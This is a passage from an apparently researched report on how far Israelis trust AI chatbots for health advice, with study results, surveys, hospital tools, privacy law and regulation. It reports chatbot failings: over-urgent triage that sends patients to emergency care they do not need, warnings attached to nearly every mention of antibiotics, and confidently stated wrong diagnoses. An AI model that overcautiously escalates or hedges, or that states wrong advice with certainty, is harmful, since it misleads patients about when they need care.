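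General chatbots could borrow the method. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared three chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's visit, in a randomised study offered to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app. Clinicians rated the conversations of the two versions with structured steps as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's health than those of the third, which had minimal instructions. Safety was similarly high in all three. Participants who used the structured versions were more likely to say they felt prepared and knew what to ask. The study did not test whether they reached the right diagnosis or went to the right place for care, and people can feel prepared without being well informed. But it suggests that a developer can improve a health conversation without a new model, as the short instruction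 did in the test by Hua and colleagues.

### Wrong answers that sound certain

Unlike K Health's system, a general chatbot rarely withholds an answer, and its wrong answers can be hard to spot. ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, named AI chatbots the most significant health technology hazard of 2026. According to Science News, its report mentions incorrect diagnoses stated with confidence, invented body parts and recommendations for dangerous products or procedures. These examples don't show how common such errors are. OpenAI cites internal data showing that many of its newer models are far less likely to make things up or to make mistakes in potentially urgent situations.

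Chatbots can also give false alarms. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested each chatbot on 112 descriptions of psychiatric problems, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each recognised all 28 emergencies, but they chose the right level of urgency in only 42%, 45.5% and 42.9% of all cases. The newer models did little better than GPT-4o. Nearly all the errors were in less urgent cases, where the models apparently tended to recommend more urgent care than the patient needed. People in distress who hear too often that they need immediate help may go to an emergency department unnecessarily or stop taking the advice seriously.

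ChatGPT Health's suicide warnings were also unreliable. OpenAI designed the tool to refer users at high risk to an American crisis line. In the Mount Sinai test, this referral appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone described how they intended to hurt themselves. A user who sees no warning might wrongly take its absence as reassurance.

Patients have difficulty catching errors of this kind because the text around them is often correct. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health listed the danger signs accurately, and only its final advice was wrong. A reader who checked each fact against a medical website would have found the explanation correct and might have trusted the advice more.

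### Hebrew and Arabic

The Oxford, Mount Sinai and Sydney tests all used English. Mount Sinai's researchers and Mahdi plan to study use in other languages. There is no known comparable test of chatbots answering patients in Hebrew or Arabic, so nobody can say whether Israelis get worse answers, or how much worse.

The nearest evidence is from Japan. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, researchers tested a model in Japanese by combining 30 descriptions of symptoms with 60 invented patients. The model repeatedly understated the urgency of symptoms that should have raised an alarm, even with settings that made its answers more consistent. Tests in English have found the same problem, so the use of Japanese may not be the cause.

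Chatbots may give somewhat worse answers in Hebrew and Arabic than in English, because language models learn from far more medical text in English. If a small change of wording in English could change a chatbot's answer from a brain bleed to a migraine, slightly misreading a Hebrew phrase might do the same. Arabic speakers have an extra difficulty, because everyday spoken Arabic differs a good deal from the written language of medical texts, and much of their paperwork from Israeli hospitals is in Hebrew. A woman who pastes a Hebrew discharge letter and asks about it in Arabic needs the chatbot to both translate and explain it. If the translation is wrong and she reads little Hebrew, she can't check the answer against the letter.

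The language of the question should matter least for lab results, since numbers, units and many test names are the same in every language. It is more likely to matter for descriptions of pain or dizziness. A health fund could measure the difference fairly cheaply by translating a set of English cases, having Hebrew- and Arabic-speaking members describe them to a chatbot in their own words, and comparing what they decide to do.

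## Does people's trust match the quality of the answers?

The survey found that 56% of Israelis trust AI interpretations of diagnoses. Whether they are right to do so depends on what they trust AI with. Trust is well calibrated when it is high where a source is reliable and low where it is not. For example, someone with well-calibrated trust might believe a chatbot's explanation of a ferritin result but call an ambulance for crushing chest pain whatever the chatbot suggests. Someone who believes both answers equally, or dismisses both, has poorly calibrated trust. A survey percentage doesn't distinguish between these people. To measure calibration, researchers have to compare how far people trust good answers with how far they trust bad ones.

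"Trust" can also mean believing an AI explanation, preferring it to a doctor's, or acting on it. Assuta's question seems to be about belief. Researchers who study how people use computers usually separate trust, a general impression of a system, from reliance, the decision to use a particular answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) argues that good reliance is hard to define in health because most people lack the knowledge to check an answer. The decision that matters may be the earlier one about whether a question is suitable for a chatbot at all. For example, a patient who can't tell whether a list of possible causes is complete can still decide not to ask a chatbot whether chest pain can wait.

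### Would people choose AI over a doctor?

Most people say they trust a doctor more than AI when a survey makes them choose. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a survey of 2,093 UK adults, which the polling firm Focaldata ran on an online panel between March 24 and 30. Half the respondents said whether they would trust an AI system or "a doctor" more to get the right outcome in four situations. The other half compared AI with a doctor "at the end of a long and busy shift".

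| Situation | Trust a doctor more | Trust AI more | Trust a tired doctor more | Trust AI more than a tired doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providing psychological therapy | 78% | 5% | 55% | 12% |
| Deciding who is treated first in an emergency department | 65% | 10% | 50% | 16% |
| Predicting which patients are most at risk of a stroke | 58% | 13% | 45% | 18% |
| Detecting skin cancer from photographs | 51% | 17% | 40% | 24% |

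Most of the others trusted both about the same. For skin cancer, 30% trusted AI and a tired doctor equally, so 54% trusted AI at least as much as the doctor. Doctors had their largest lead in therapy, which depends on a human relationship, and their smallest in reading photographs, a task that suits software. People therefore seem to vary their trust sensibly with the task, at least broadly.

The survey also asked what should happen if an AI system approved by the National Health Service (NHS) disagreed with the respondent's own doctor about a diagnosis. Most respondents (55%) wanted a second doctor to review the case, while 26% wanted their own doctor to decide and 9% wanted to decide themselves. Only 7% would follow the AI, even though that option was conditional on evidence that the AI was more accurate than doctors in such cases. Respondents could pick only one answer, and a second doctor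 is an attractive choice when it is free.

People were wary of AI in clinics more generally. They split almost evenly on whether the NHS should use it to help with clinical decisions (37% for, 38% against), and the most common feeling about it was anxiety over safety and accuracy (39%). Three-quarters wanted official approval for AI tools used in patient care, even if that slowed adoption, and 36% said a professional must always review AI decisions about their care. Among people who had never knowingly seen a health professional use a chatbot in a consultation, 55% would be uncomfortable with it. Of the 171 who had seen it, 54% were comfortable with it.

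Many of the same people use chatbots for their own health. Of the 72% who had ever used one, 36% had asked for health advice in addition to contacting a family doctor or another NHS service, and 21% had done so instead. The youngest adults were the most opposed to AI in clinical decisions (49%), yet 88% of them used chatbots. Among people who had used chatbots for health, 46% listed convenience in their top three reasons, and only 14% listed expecting the advice to be good enough.

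These answers are compatible with Assuta's 56%. A woman can believe a chatbot's explanation of her scan and still want a doctor to decide on the operation, so she would say yes to Assuta's pollster and choose the doctor when answering the British questions. Those questions were about AI systems making or guiding clinical decisions, with a doctor as the alternative, but a doctor is often unavailable when people turn to a chatbot.

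### Can people tell a good answer from a bad one?

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's trust matches the quality of the answers. The researchers took 150 real patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate. The researchers then chose 30 AI answers of each kind and 30 doctors' replies, and showed each participant ten of these at random. They ran three experiments with about 100 people in each.

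In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing the source. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the less accurate ones and 81% of the doctors'. On a five-point scale, their trustworthiness ratings averaged 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 respectively. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly among the three types of answer.

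The most relevant figure for calibration is the fall from 95% to 87%, which is small given how differently physicians rated the answers. But the comparison with doctors is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Replies from HealthTap's doctors averaged about 47 words, and some were garbled. Six other physicians, who rated the answers without knowing who wrote them, found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors and the AI. The "less accurate" group also included answers that most of the physicians had only marked "maybe".

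In the third experiment, each answer carried a label naming its source as a doctor, AI or a doctor assisted by AI. Participants found accurate AI answers more trustworthy when they were labelled as a doctor's, but that label did not increase their trust in the less accurate ones. Participants may therefore have noticed some difference in quality that barely showed in their other ratings.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. Someone who believed everything it wrote would have accepted a doubtful answer 44 times in 100. Believing everything does less harm with a model that is wrong five times in 100, although its errors may be harder to notice among so many good answers.

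A more recent experiment found people much better at spotting errors. Denecke and Gabarron (*But it sounded confident*, 2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Ten of the answers were accurate and five were not. On average, 75% of participants accepted an accurate answer and 23% accepted an inaccurate one, a gap of 52 percentage points, compared with 8 in the earlier experiment. Neither age nor confidence in understanding health information made a significant difference to trust.

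The test probably made the wrong answers too easy to spot. The researchers had an AI tool write them deliberately, and no clinician checked which answers were right and which were wrong. Every participant saw all 15 conversations, apparently in the same order, with each wrong answer just after a right one about the same complaint. Even so, 36% accepted the wrong answer about the headache and 27% accepted the one about chest pain, though both symptoms can mean an emergency. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants would seek a second opinion. Participants also tended to find the chatbot confident even when its wording was tentative, so a cautious tone may not make people more careful.

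People who can't judge medical advice themselves seem to rely on whether it sounds right. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), 1,502 US adults rated the credibility of advice attributed to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The human nurse averaged 3.53 out of 5, the AI nurse 3.13 and ChatGPT 3.21. The study also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. Advice that did averaged 3.46 and advice that did not averaged 3.12, although both were accurate. That difference was about as large as the one between the human nurse and the two AI sources.

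Surprising advice reduced trust more than twice as much for chest pain as for a question about eggs and cholesterol. In the chest pain case, the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Distrusting such advice is the safer mistake, since it leads to a wasted trip rather than an untreated heart attack. But the same distrust could lead a patient who expects reassurance to ignore a warning. People sceptical of doctors in general rated the AI nurse as more competent than other participants did, though they did not do the same for ChatGPT. Some of those who trust medical AI most may therefore be the least likely to check its advice with a doctor.

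Practice alone may not teach people how much to trust AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people answered questions with AI advice of varying reliability. Participants who learned the right answers afterwards adjusted how much they relied on the AI, while the others showed no significant adjustment. In the last rounds without feedback, the AI changed the minds of 89% of participants who had been unsure in one experiment, and 44% of those who had been confident in another. Reliance fell to about chance level only when people were already very confident and had repeatedly seen that the AI was unhelpful.

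People rarely get this kind of feedback on health questions. A sore throat gets better whether the chatbot was right or wrong about its cause, and a person who never sees a doctor may never learn the cause. In the Israeli study, 53% knew that AI can give false information and 38% checked its answers. This is consistent with the lack of feedback, since knowing that AI makes errors doesn't help people spot a particular one.

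### What do people do with the advice?

People often report acting on a chatbot's advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people said they had followed AI advice on matters such as health after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment in which few people accepted moral advice that the AI justified badly. Records of behavior are better evidence than self-reports, and the largest set comes from a hospital in Sichuan, China.

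Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered some patients a health chatbot after they had booked an outpatient appointment in June or early July 2025. The comparison covers 11,666 visits to the same doctors, half of them by patients with the offer. Only 17% of those patients used the chatbot, but the offer lowered the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points from about 23%. The researchers estimate that, among patients who used the chatbot, it lowered the share of visits ending in a prescription by 27 points and raised the share with a test by 16 points.

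The conversations help explain the change. The chatbot attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended tests without caution in 94.5% of its mentions of them. Six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed the same pattern when the researchers gave them the patients' opening messages. The researchers suspect that developers fear liability for a harmful drug more than for an unnecessary scan. Patients then brought this bias to their doctors, and it most affected doctors who said they welcomed patients' own knowledge.

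It is hard to say whether these patients were better off. Chinese hospitals have long overprescribed antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been useful. Total spending did not change significantly. Patients with the offer were 1.2 points less likely to return within two weeks. This result was borderline statistically significant, and it could reflect better care or people not coming back for other reasons.

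Hospital records from this experiment showed no meaningful difference between patients with and without chatbot access in whether they bought the prescribed medicines or completed the tests. But in a survey after the visit, 84.5% of those with access said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, which may explain some of the contrast.

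Access to the chatbot did not make patients miss their appointments either. This is reassuring only about people who have already decided to see a doctor, because everyone in the experiment had booked before receiving the link. The experiment can't show how many people ask a chatbot first and never book. The hospital is also not much like an Israeli clinic, since its patients were mostly rural and went straight to specialists without seeing a family doctor first.

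Evidence on people who never book an appointment comes mainly from polls. In the King's College London survey, 21% of those who had used AI for health (about 9% of all adults) had decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot told them. In the same group, 76% said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional advice, although they were not asked whether they did. *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, found that 22.3% had postponed a visit because AI reassured them and 25.3% had sought care because AI recommended it. In a Gallup poll of Americans, 14% of those who had recently used AI for health reported skipping a visit.

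A survey of 2,000 people by AXA Health found that 59% of those who check symptoms with AI had delayed speaking to a professional because it reassured them, according to Employee Benefits. AI had also worried 57% into seeking unnecessary appointments. AXA Health is a British insurer that sells private medical cover, so it has a commercial interest in people looking for medical support beyond a free chatbot, but it published favorable results too. 68% felt more confident discussing symptoms at appointments, and 78% of AI users said it had helped them understand medical terms, test results or treatment plans. A delay of one day could count towards the 59%, which may partly explain why it is nearly three times the 21% in the King's College survey.

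Trust seems to be weakly linked to delaying care. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults*, asked 2,460 Chinese adults whether ChatGPT's advice had ever caused them to postpone or cancel medical care. Higher trust went with slightly higher odds of saying yes (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.18). Frequent use accounted for part of the link. Frequent users have more chances to put off a visit, so asking whether it has "ever" happened would produce some link even if each conversation were equally safe.

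None of these polls established whether the people who stayed away needed a doctor. Doctors in Switzerland described a patient who clearly did (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024, *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*). The patient relied on a wrong assessment by ChatGPT and was treated late for a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, often a warning of a stroke. The report appeared in February 2024, so it involved an early model. Like the story of the Israeli patient with the blood clot, this case can't show how often such things happen.

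### Does AI make people more worried or less?

Checking symptoms online appears to make some people feel worse and others better. *Position* (2025), which argues that overcautious AI answers are themselves dangerous, cites research on online symptom checking before chatbots. People with high health anxiety felt worse after checking, while those with little felt relieved. A chatbot that adds a warning to every answer might therefore do most users no harm but make a few more anxious.

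Patients who kept diaries for *More than Decision Support* (2026) mostly described relief. One learned from a chatbot that low blood pressure might explain her symptoms, why it happens, how to ease it and when to seek care. She wrote that this made her feel "respected and guided". Others valued knowing what to expect before a procedure or a visit. People can also feel reassured by a wrong explanation, so these diaries can't show whether the relief was justified.

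In the Polish survey *Generative AI use before medical visits*, people who trusted AI more reported less added anxiety (a fairly strong correlation of −0.54). Trust may make an answer soothing, but a frightening answer may also make people trust AI less, or calm people may be more trusting to begin with. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* concludes that there is still no direct evidence that AI causes cyberchondria, a spiral of worry and repeated online searching. Among British users, 53% thought asking AI for health advice was good for their own mental health and 18% thought it was bad.

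### Misplaced confidence or better-prepared patients?

The worry about misplaced confidence rests mainly on experiments in which people accepted some dangerous answers, judged advice by whether it sounded right, and did not adjust their trust in an unreliable source unless someone showed them the correct answer. About a fifth of users also say a chatbot has kept them from seeing a doctor. Together, these findings make Assuta's 56% look like a warning. The argument is weakest in moving from belief to injury, because no study described here counts how many people came to harm.

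The more hopeful reading is that patients use AI to prepare for a doctor. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 Chinese users, who described using AI to judge how serious a symptom was, prepare questions and make sense of the diagnosis afterwards. In a survey of 546 others, people who rated AI's explanations one point higher on a five-point scale rated their understanding of the doctor's diagnosis 0.65 points higher. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.20 points more trust in doctors, so through understanding, a one-point higher rating of AI's explanations went with 0.13 points more trust (0.65 × 0.20). This effect is small, and people who give generous ratings to everything would produce a similar pattern. The survey also included only people who had both used AI and seen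 a professional in the past six months, so it left out those who used AI but didn't see a professional.

A randomised trial offers firmer support, though for a different kind of tool. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot built to question patients before they see a specialist and write a report for the doctor. Among 2,069 patients, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for those who used it alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. Patients found communication easier, and specialists rated the coordination of care much higher. The report may explain much of this improvement, and a person who consults ChatGPT at home brings no such report. In Sichuan, where patients had only their own conversation with the chatbot, those with access found communication with the doctor slightly less smooth. The doctors tended to describe these patients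 as clearer and better informed, but there were too few doctors for a firm result.

The two readings may describe the same people at different moments. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* found that patients compared a chatbot's answers with their doctors' explanations, trusting it more when the two agreed and less when they conflicted. Someone who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis she already has, as Assuta's trust question implies, can calibrate her trust this way, but someone whom the chatbot persuades to stay at home has no doctor's explanation to compare. If this is right, 56% would be less worrying as a measure of trust in explanations than as a measure of trust in advice about whether to see a doctor.

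The number of people in each position is therefore unknown, and so is the balance of benefit and harm. Hutnyan (2026) writes in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that medicine still knows "next to nothing" about what happens when patients use general chatbots on their own. The Sichuan experiment's method is an exception, but it used a hospital's chatbot and studied people who had already decided to see a doctor. To find out whether trust leads people to the right place, researchers would have to start at the first symptom and follow even the people who never make an appointment until it is clear what was wrong with them.

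## How are Israeli hospitals, health funds and the state responding?

Israeli hospitals and health funds are adopting AI quickly, but mostly for doctors, whereas Assuta's survey concerns patients who consult AI on their own. Patients at home usually can't check an answer the way a doctor can, against her training and the patient in front of her. They also bear the consequences themselves, with no doctor responsible for the decision.

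### Assuta's assistant and other tools for doctors

The assistant that Assuta and Microsoft were developing in August 2026 is designed for doctors to use at every stage of a visit, according to The Jerusalem Post. Before the visit, it summarizes the medical record for the doctor, including earlier diagnoses, medicines, recent tests, treatments already tried and changes in the patient's condition. During the visit, it transcribes the conversation, subject to the necessary approvals and privacy rules. It then drafts a document with the patient's complaints and history, the examination findings, the doctor's assessment and the recommendations, which the doctor must review, correct and approve before it enters the record. After the visit, according to the plan, the system will also be able to identify when a patient needs a test or another appointment and help book it.

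The approval step guards against three errors that the developers expect: leaving out a detail, confusing one patient with another, and inventing something that was not in the documents. Gefen (2026), in *הרופאה נתנה ל-AI לסכם את הביקור* ("The doctor let AI summarise the visit"), describes a patient who agreed to let an AI system document her conversation with a urologist, then read in the medical letter that she took psychedelic mushrooms, which was entirely false. Ran Balicer, head of innovation at the health fund Clalit, told Gefen that every AI tool will make some mistakes. Similar tools are being tested in Israel.

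Assuta's assistant doesn't directly help a patient at home, who can't ask it what a ferritin value means or whether chest pain can wait until morning. She may benefit if shorter visits free up appointments, and she may get a fuller letter to take away. But if she pastes that letter into a chatbot, the chatbot will normally treat any invented detail in it as fact. The patient was in the room, so she is well placed to catch such a mistake, as the woman in Gefen's article did.

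Sheba Medical Center has gone further, announcing in July 2026 that its physicians, nurses and researchers would get ChatGPT for Healthcare, a general-purpose tool that OpenAI makes for health care organisations. The tool draws on published studies, clinical guidelines and public health sources, and provides citations and dates so that clinicians can check the evidence, according to i24NEWS's *Israeli hospital partners with OpenAI in hospital's first international AI deployment* (2026). Sheba can add its own protocols, and its clinicians remain responsible for the final decision.

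Estimates of how many Israeli doctors already use AI are guesswork. In *סימולציה של חמלה* ("A simulation of compassion"), a panel that ynet published in December 2026 as sponsored content, Balicer said more than 40% of American doctors use AI and complained that no authority supervises the product they use. David Zeltser, head of research and development at Ichilov hospital in Tel Aviv, replied that he was sure the Israeli figure was similar or higher. He saw no way to prevent doctors from using AI and preferred to teach staff which tool suits which task.

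### What can patients ask their hospital or health fund?

Sheba is also piloting ChatGPT on its internal medicine wards and its high-risk pregnancy ward, where patients use it to receive information from their own medical record. Avi Tsur, chief medical officer of ARC, Sheba's innovation centre, told Yofe that the hospital had chosen to make use of the trend rather than fight it. The pilot is meant to test whether patients understand their diagnosis and treatment plan better, feel more secure and cope better with their condition.

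This is close to what Assuta's trust question seems to measure. A hospital ward is also a fairly safe place to start, because patients can ask a nurse about anything that sounds wrong. But feeling secure is a poor measure of success by itself. Sheba would learn more about whether patients' trust is well calibrated if it also checked how often the explanations were correct and whether patients noticed when they were not.

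The health fund Meuhedet has a service in its app called Meuhedet AI, which members use by typing or speaking. The Jerusalem Post, in an article written with the fund, gives typical requests: whether a member can see a doctor without her card, where to get vaccinated before a year in India, or how to get a sick note for last Sunday. The service grew out of a digital assistant that had helped tens of thousands of members find new or cancelled appointment slots.

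At launch, Meuhedet AI found documents, services and appointments but did not explain test results. The fund promised that members would soon be able to ask what last week's blood test meant, but it is unclear whether that feature has arrived. The Jerusalem Post also reported a promise of service in any language, which would matter most to members who struggle with Hebrew medical documents.

At launch, the service would show a member where to find her ferritin result but leave her to ask ChatGPT what it meant. A health fund could answer that question better than a general chatbot because the fund has her earlier results and can pass a worrying one to her doctor. The fund would also be responsible for its answer, which may be one reason funds are cautious.

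This report has no examples of AI tools that Clalit, Maccabi or Leumit offered members by late 2026, though they may have offered some. Leumit's known projects are for staff. Adam Arutz, its head of information security, described internal AI tools with strict data controls, and a planned mental health tool that would record therapy sessions with the patient's consent and summarise them.

The public system has some AI that talks to patients. Liron Zohar, deputy head of the Health Ministry's technology division, described a system for psychiatric intake to the Knesset's Health Committee in January 2025. The patient speaks in Hebrew with a figure on a screen, and the software analyses the answers, and sometimes the voice, to flag whether a professional should step in, according to the committee's minutes. About half the countries in the World Health Organization's European region, which includes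 Israel, offer patients medical chatbots, Gal (2026) reports in the newspaper Maariv.

### Can Israelis use ChatGPT's health service?

OpenAI has built for Americans roughly what the Israeli health funds could build for their members. In January 2026 it opened ChatGPT Health to a limited group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to Thurrott's *Health in ChatGPT is Rolling Out to All US Users*. Israel was not excluded, but OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT Health?* limited the main feature, the link to medical records, to the United States.

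OpenAI released the full version of Health in ChatGPT to US users in July, according to its announcement, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Users can connect their medical records and Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health data. The service can compare tests over time, explain medical documents and help a user prepare for an appointment, as the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported. Anthropic announced a similar function for Claude in January, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Health Can Understand Users' Medical Data*.

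Launching Health in ChatGPT in Israel would not by itself connect it to Israelis' medical records. The service reaches hospital records through two American systems, Epic and Oracle Health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Israelis' records are held mainly by their health funds, which would have to agree to a connection and build it. Until then, Israelis who want a chatbot to see their results have to paste or photograph them.

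| Tool | Who asks the questions | Does it explain results to patients? | Can Israelis use it at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuta and Microsoft's assistant | Doctors | No | No |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare at Sheba | Hospital staff | No | No |
| Sheba's pilot | Patients on some wards | Yes, it explains the diagnosis and treatment plan | Apparently only in hospital |
| Meuhedet AI | Members of the fund | Not at launch, but promised | Yes |
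| Health in ChatGPT | US users | Yes, using connected records | Not at its July 2026 launch |
| An ordinary chatbot | Anyone | Yes, if the user supplies them | Yes |

Connecting chatbots to medical records would solve only part of the problem that the Oxford experiment exposed. A patient would no longer need to mention her diabetes or last month's infection, but she would still need to say that today's headache began suddenly, because that isn't in her records yet. Connected records should therefore improve explanations of test results more than advice about new symptoms.

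### What do Israeli doctors advise?

The ynet health conference of November 17, 2026 included a panel on consulting chatbots about health. None of the three speakers told patients to stop using them. Jacob Sosna, who runs the imaging division at Hadassah hospital in Jerusalem, told Yofe before the event that people needn't be afraid to ask medical questions but shouldn't accept the answers uncritically. He wants the final decision to rest on professional judgement and the personal relationship with the patient.

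Liat Nadai Arad, who directs a data and AI unit at Ichilov, said a chatbot can be as useful for a health question as for a cake recipe, but a wrong answer about health can do far more damage. She thinks most people don't know how to phrase a question well, and that the result can be dangerous. Tsur said doctors and patients use the same tools but don't always get the same answers. Both remarks fit the Oxford results.

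Speakers at the conference also warned of wrong diagnoses that alarm patients, according to Hadar's *קודם תפענחו לבד, ואז תפנו ל-AI* (2026) ("First interpret it yourselves, then turn to AI"). They warned too that trainees could lose their skills and that doctors could end up approving AI's conclusions without scrutiny.

Shahar Shelly, who directs the neurology department at Rambam hospital in Haifa, has explained in more detail how AI can alarm patients. Physicians there see more patients who consulted AI before their appointment, some of whom ask for extensive tests that several platforms have recommended. American Friends of Rambam's *Dr. AI Will See You Now* (2026) reports his view that AI is "exceptionally powerful at identifying possibilities" but lacks the judgement to decide which ones to test for. Like Ariel at Clalit, he worries about harmless findings on MRI scans. Research at the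 Technion, where Shelly heads an AI laboratory, found that AI systems tend to recommend comprehensive testing to minimise risk.

That seems to conflict with the study by Clalit and Ben-Gurion University, in which models recommended an unnecessary test or treatment only 5.4% of the time. Part of the explanation may be that patients ask more than one chatbot. If three chatbots each made this mistake at that rate, and their errors were independent, at least one would make it in about 15% of cases (1 − 0.946³), and an anxious patient would probably bring that answer to the doctor. Real chatbots tend to make mistakes on the same topics, which would lower the figure.

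Doctors' experience is also one-sided, because they meet patients whom a chatbot frightened into coming but meet those it persuaded to stay at home only if something goes badly wrong. The warnings at the conference may therefore understate the danger of false reassurance. Gueta reported in July 2026 that a Florida man was suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT played down his symptoms and recommended staying at home before he suffered a life-threatening clot in the lungs. Ronen Arbel, who leads innovation and research in Clalit's community services, commented that a chatbot can give a different answer each time because of how the model works.

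Shelly supports using AI to improve diagnosis, make clinics more efficient and widen access to care, with physicians overseeing it. When ChatGPT raised the possibility that a patient had a blood clot, a doctor at Rambam took the suggestion seriously, according to Walla, and doctors there found the clot. The least risky way for a patient to follow this advice is to bring the chatbot's answer to the appointment and ask the doctor for the evidence for and against it. This doesn't help someone who is still deciding whether to make an appointment.

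### Who protects a record that a patient pastes in?

Israeli law protects a medical record best while a doctor, hospital or health fund holds it. The Patient's Rights Law of 1996 requires them to keep it confidential. The Protection of Privacy Law of 1981, which the Knesset strengthened with an amendment in force since August 2025, treats medical information as especially sensitive. Neither law stops a patient from giving her own record to anyone she chooses. Once she pastes it into a foreign company's chatbot, its protection depends largely on the company's terms and on how far Israeli authorities can enforce the privacy law abroad, which is uncertain.

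Americans are in a similar position. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers only certain holders of data, such as health care providers and insurers, so it doesn't cover information shared with ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). OpenAI says it keeps data in the health service separate from other chats and doesn't train its models on it. Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham says the most conservative approach is to assume that anything a person uploads "will no longer be private", Smithsonian Magazine reports.

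The hospital and the patient can use the same company's models on very different terms. Sheba's agreement with OpenAI bars training on the hospital's data and provides for data isolation and audits, according to i24NEWS. A patient who uploads a photo of her discharge letter to a chatbot is protected only by her account settings. She can reduce the risk by covering her name and identity number, which the chatbot doesn't need in order to explain a blood count.

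### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

When a doctor relies on AI and harms a patient, the patient can sue for negligence as before. Gadi Neuman expects that without regulation, the courts may have to decide whether a doctor's AI-based decision was justifiable. Neuman is a former deputy director of Beilinson hospital and vice president of Lema'anchem, a non-profit that helps patients navigate the health system.

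Someone who acted on a chatbot's advice alone has no treating doctor to sue and would have to sue the developer. The outcome is hard to predict because Israel's general rules on negligence and defective products are much older than chatbots. The claimant would need the saved conversation, since asking the same question again may produce a different answer, and would have to show that with better advice they would have reached hospital in time. The Florida case may show how an American court handles these points, but it would not bind an Israeli court.

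### What has the state done so far?

The Health Ministry must approve medical devices that run on AI, but not open tools such as ChatGPT. It has also published principles for AI in health care, which Zohar called a "breathing document" because the ministry expects to keep changing them. In January 2023 the Israel Democracy Institute welcomed the effort but criticized an early draft, telling the ministry that it had translated an American document from 2021 one to one, without the work needed to adapt it to Israel.

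The Knesset's Health Committee discussed doctors' use of open tools in a separate session. It probably met in the first half of 2025, since Ynetnews' *Doctors are using AI, but data is lacking* names Uriel Buso as health minister and he left office that July. Rabbi Yossi Erblich, who chairs Lema'anchem, had written to Buso about several incidents in which improper use of AI had endangered patients' lives. Zohar said the ministry's review had found no harmful events, though such cases might exist. The ministry had no dedicated budget for AI, and neither it nor the health funds could say how widely doctors used AI.

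The finding of no harmful events means little because nobody is tracking them. Ron Katz, the acting chair, asked the ministry to survey doctors anonymously, including on whether they tell patients that they use AI, and to give an update within a month. It is unclear whether the survey took place. The request did not cover patients who consult chatbots themselves. Harm to them would be even harder to trace, because the conversation stays on their phone and may never be recorded in the hospital file.

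The ministry turned to restrictions in 2026, issuing a directive in March, when cyber threats against the health system rose during a military operation. In June it blocked outside tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on computers connected to government hospitals' networks. Hadar's *משרד הבריאות חסם את ה-AI בבתי החולים, אבל הסיכונים דווקא גדלו* (2026) ("The Health Ministry blocked AI in hospitals, but the risks actually grew") cites a doctor who says he carries his own laptop instead. He doesn't use AI for diagnosis, but says it cuts the time he spends on a presentation to a third and on a research grant application to a tenth.

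Shelly told Hadar that the block closes one route by which an attacker could enter the hospital's systems. Staff can still leak sensitive information by typing it into a phone. The ministry says it is working on secure ways to expand the use of AI on these networks. Sheba, a government hospital, announced its agreement with OpenAI about five weeks after the block, which suggests that the state objects more to uncontrolled access than to ChatGPT itself.

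In June 2026 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on their use of AI. His office had sent a questionnaire to ministries, health funds, government hospitals, cities and other bodies, and 70 replied, describing their position in December 2025. Of these, 18% had adopted a strategy or policy for AI, about a third had no internal guidelines on using it, and 58% had given it no dedicated budget from 2023 to 2025. They reported 144 AI projects, of which 32% were in full use.

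Among bodies that answer the public with chatbots or other automated systems, 39% don't tell people in advance that they are dealing with a machine. When asked about the main risks of AI, 74% of the bodies named data security, while only 7% to 12% named problems of transparency, fairness or public trust. The Comptroller gave no separate figures for health bodies, so the health funds and hospitals may be doing better or worse.

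### Lighter or stricter rules?

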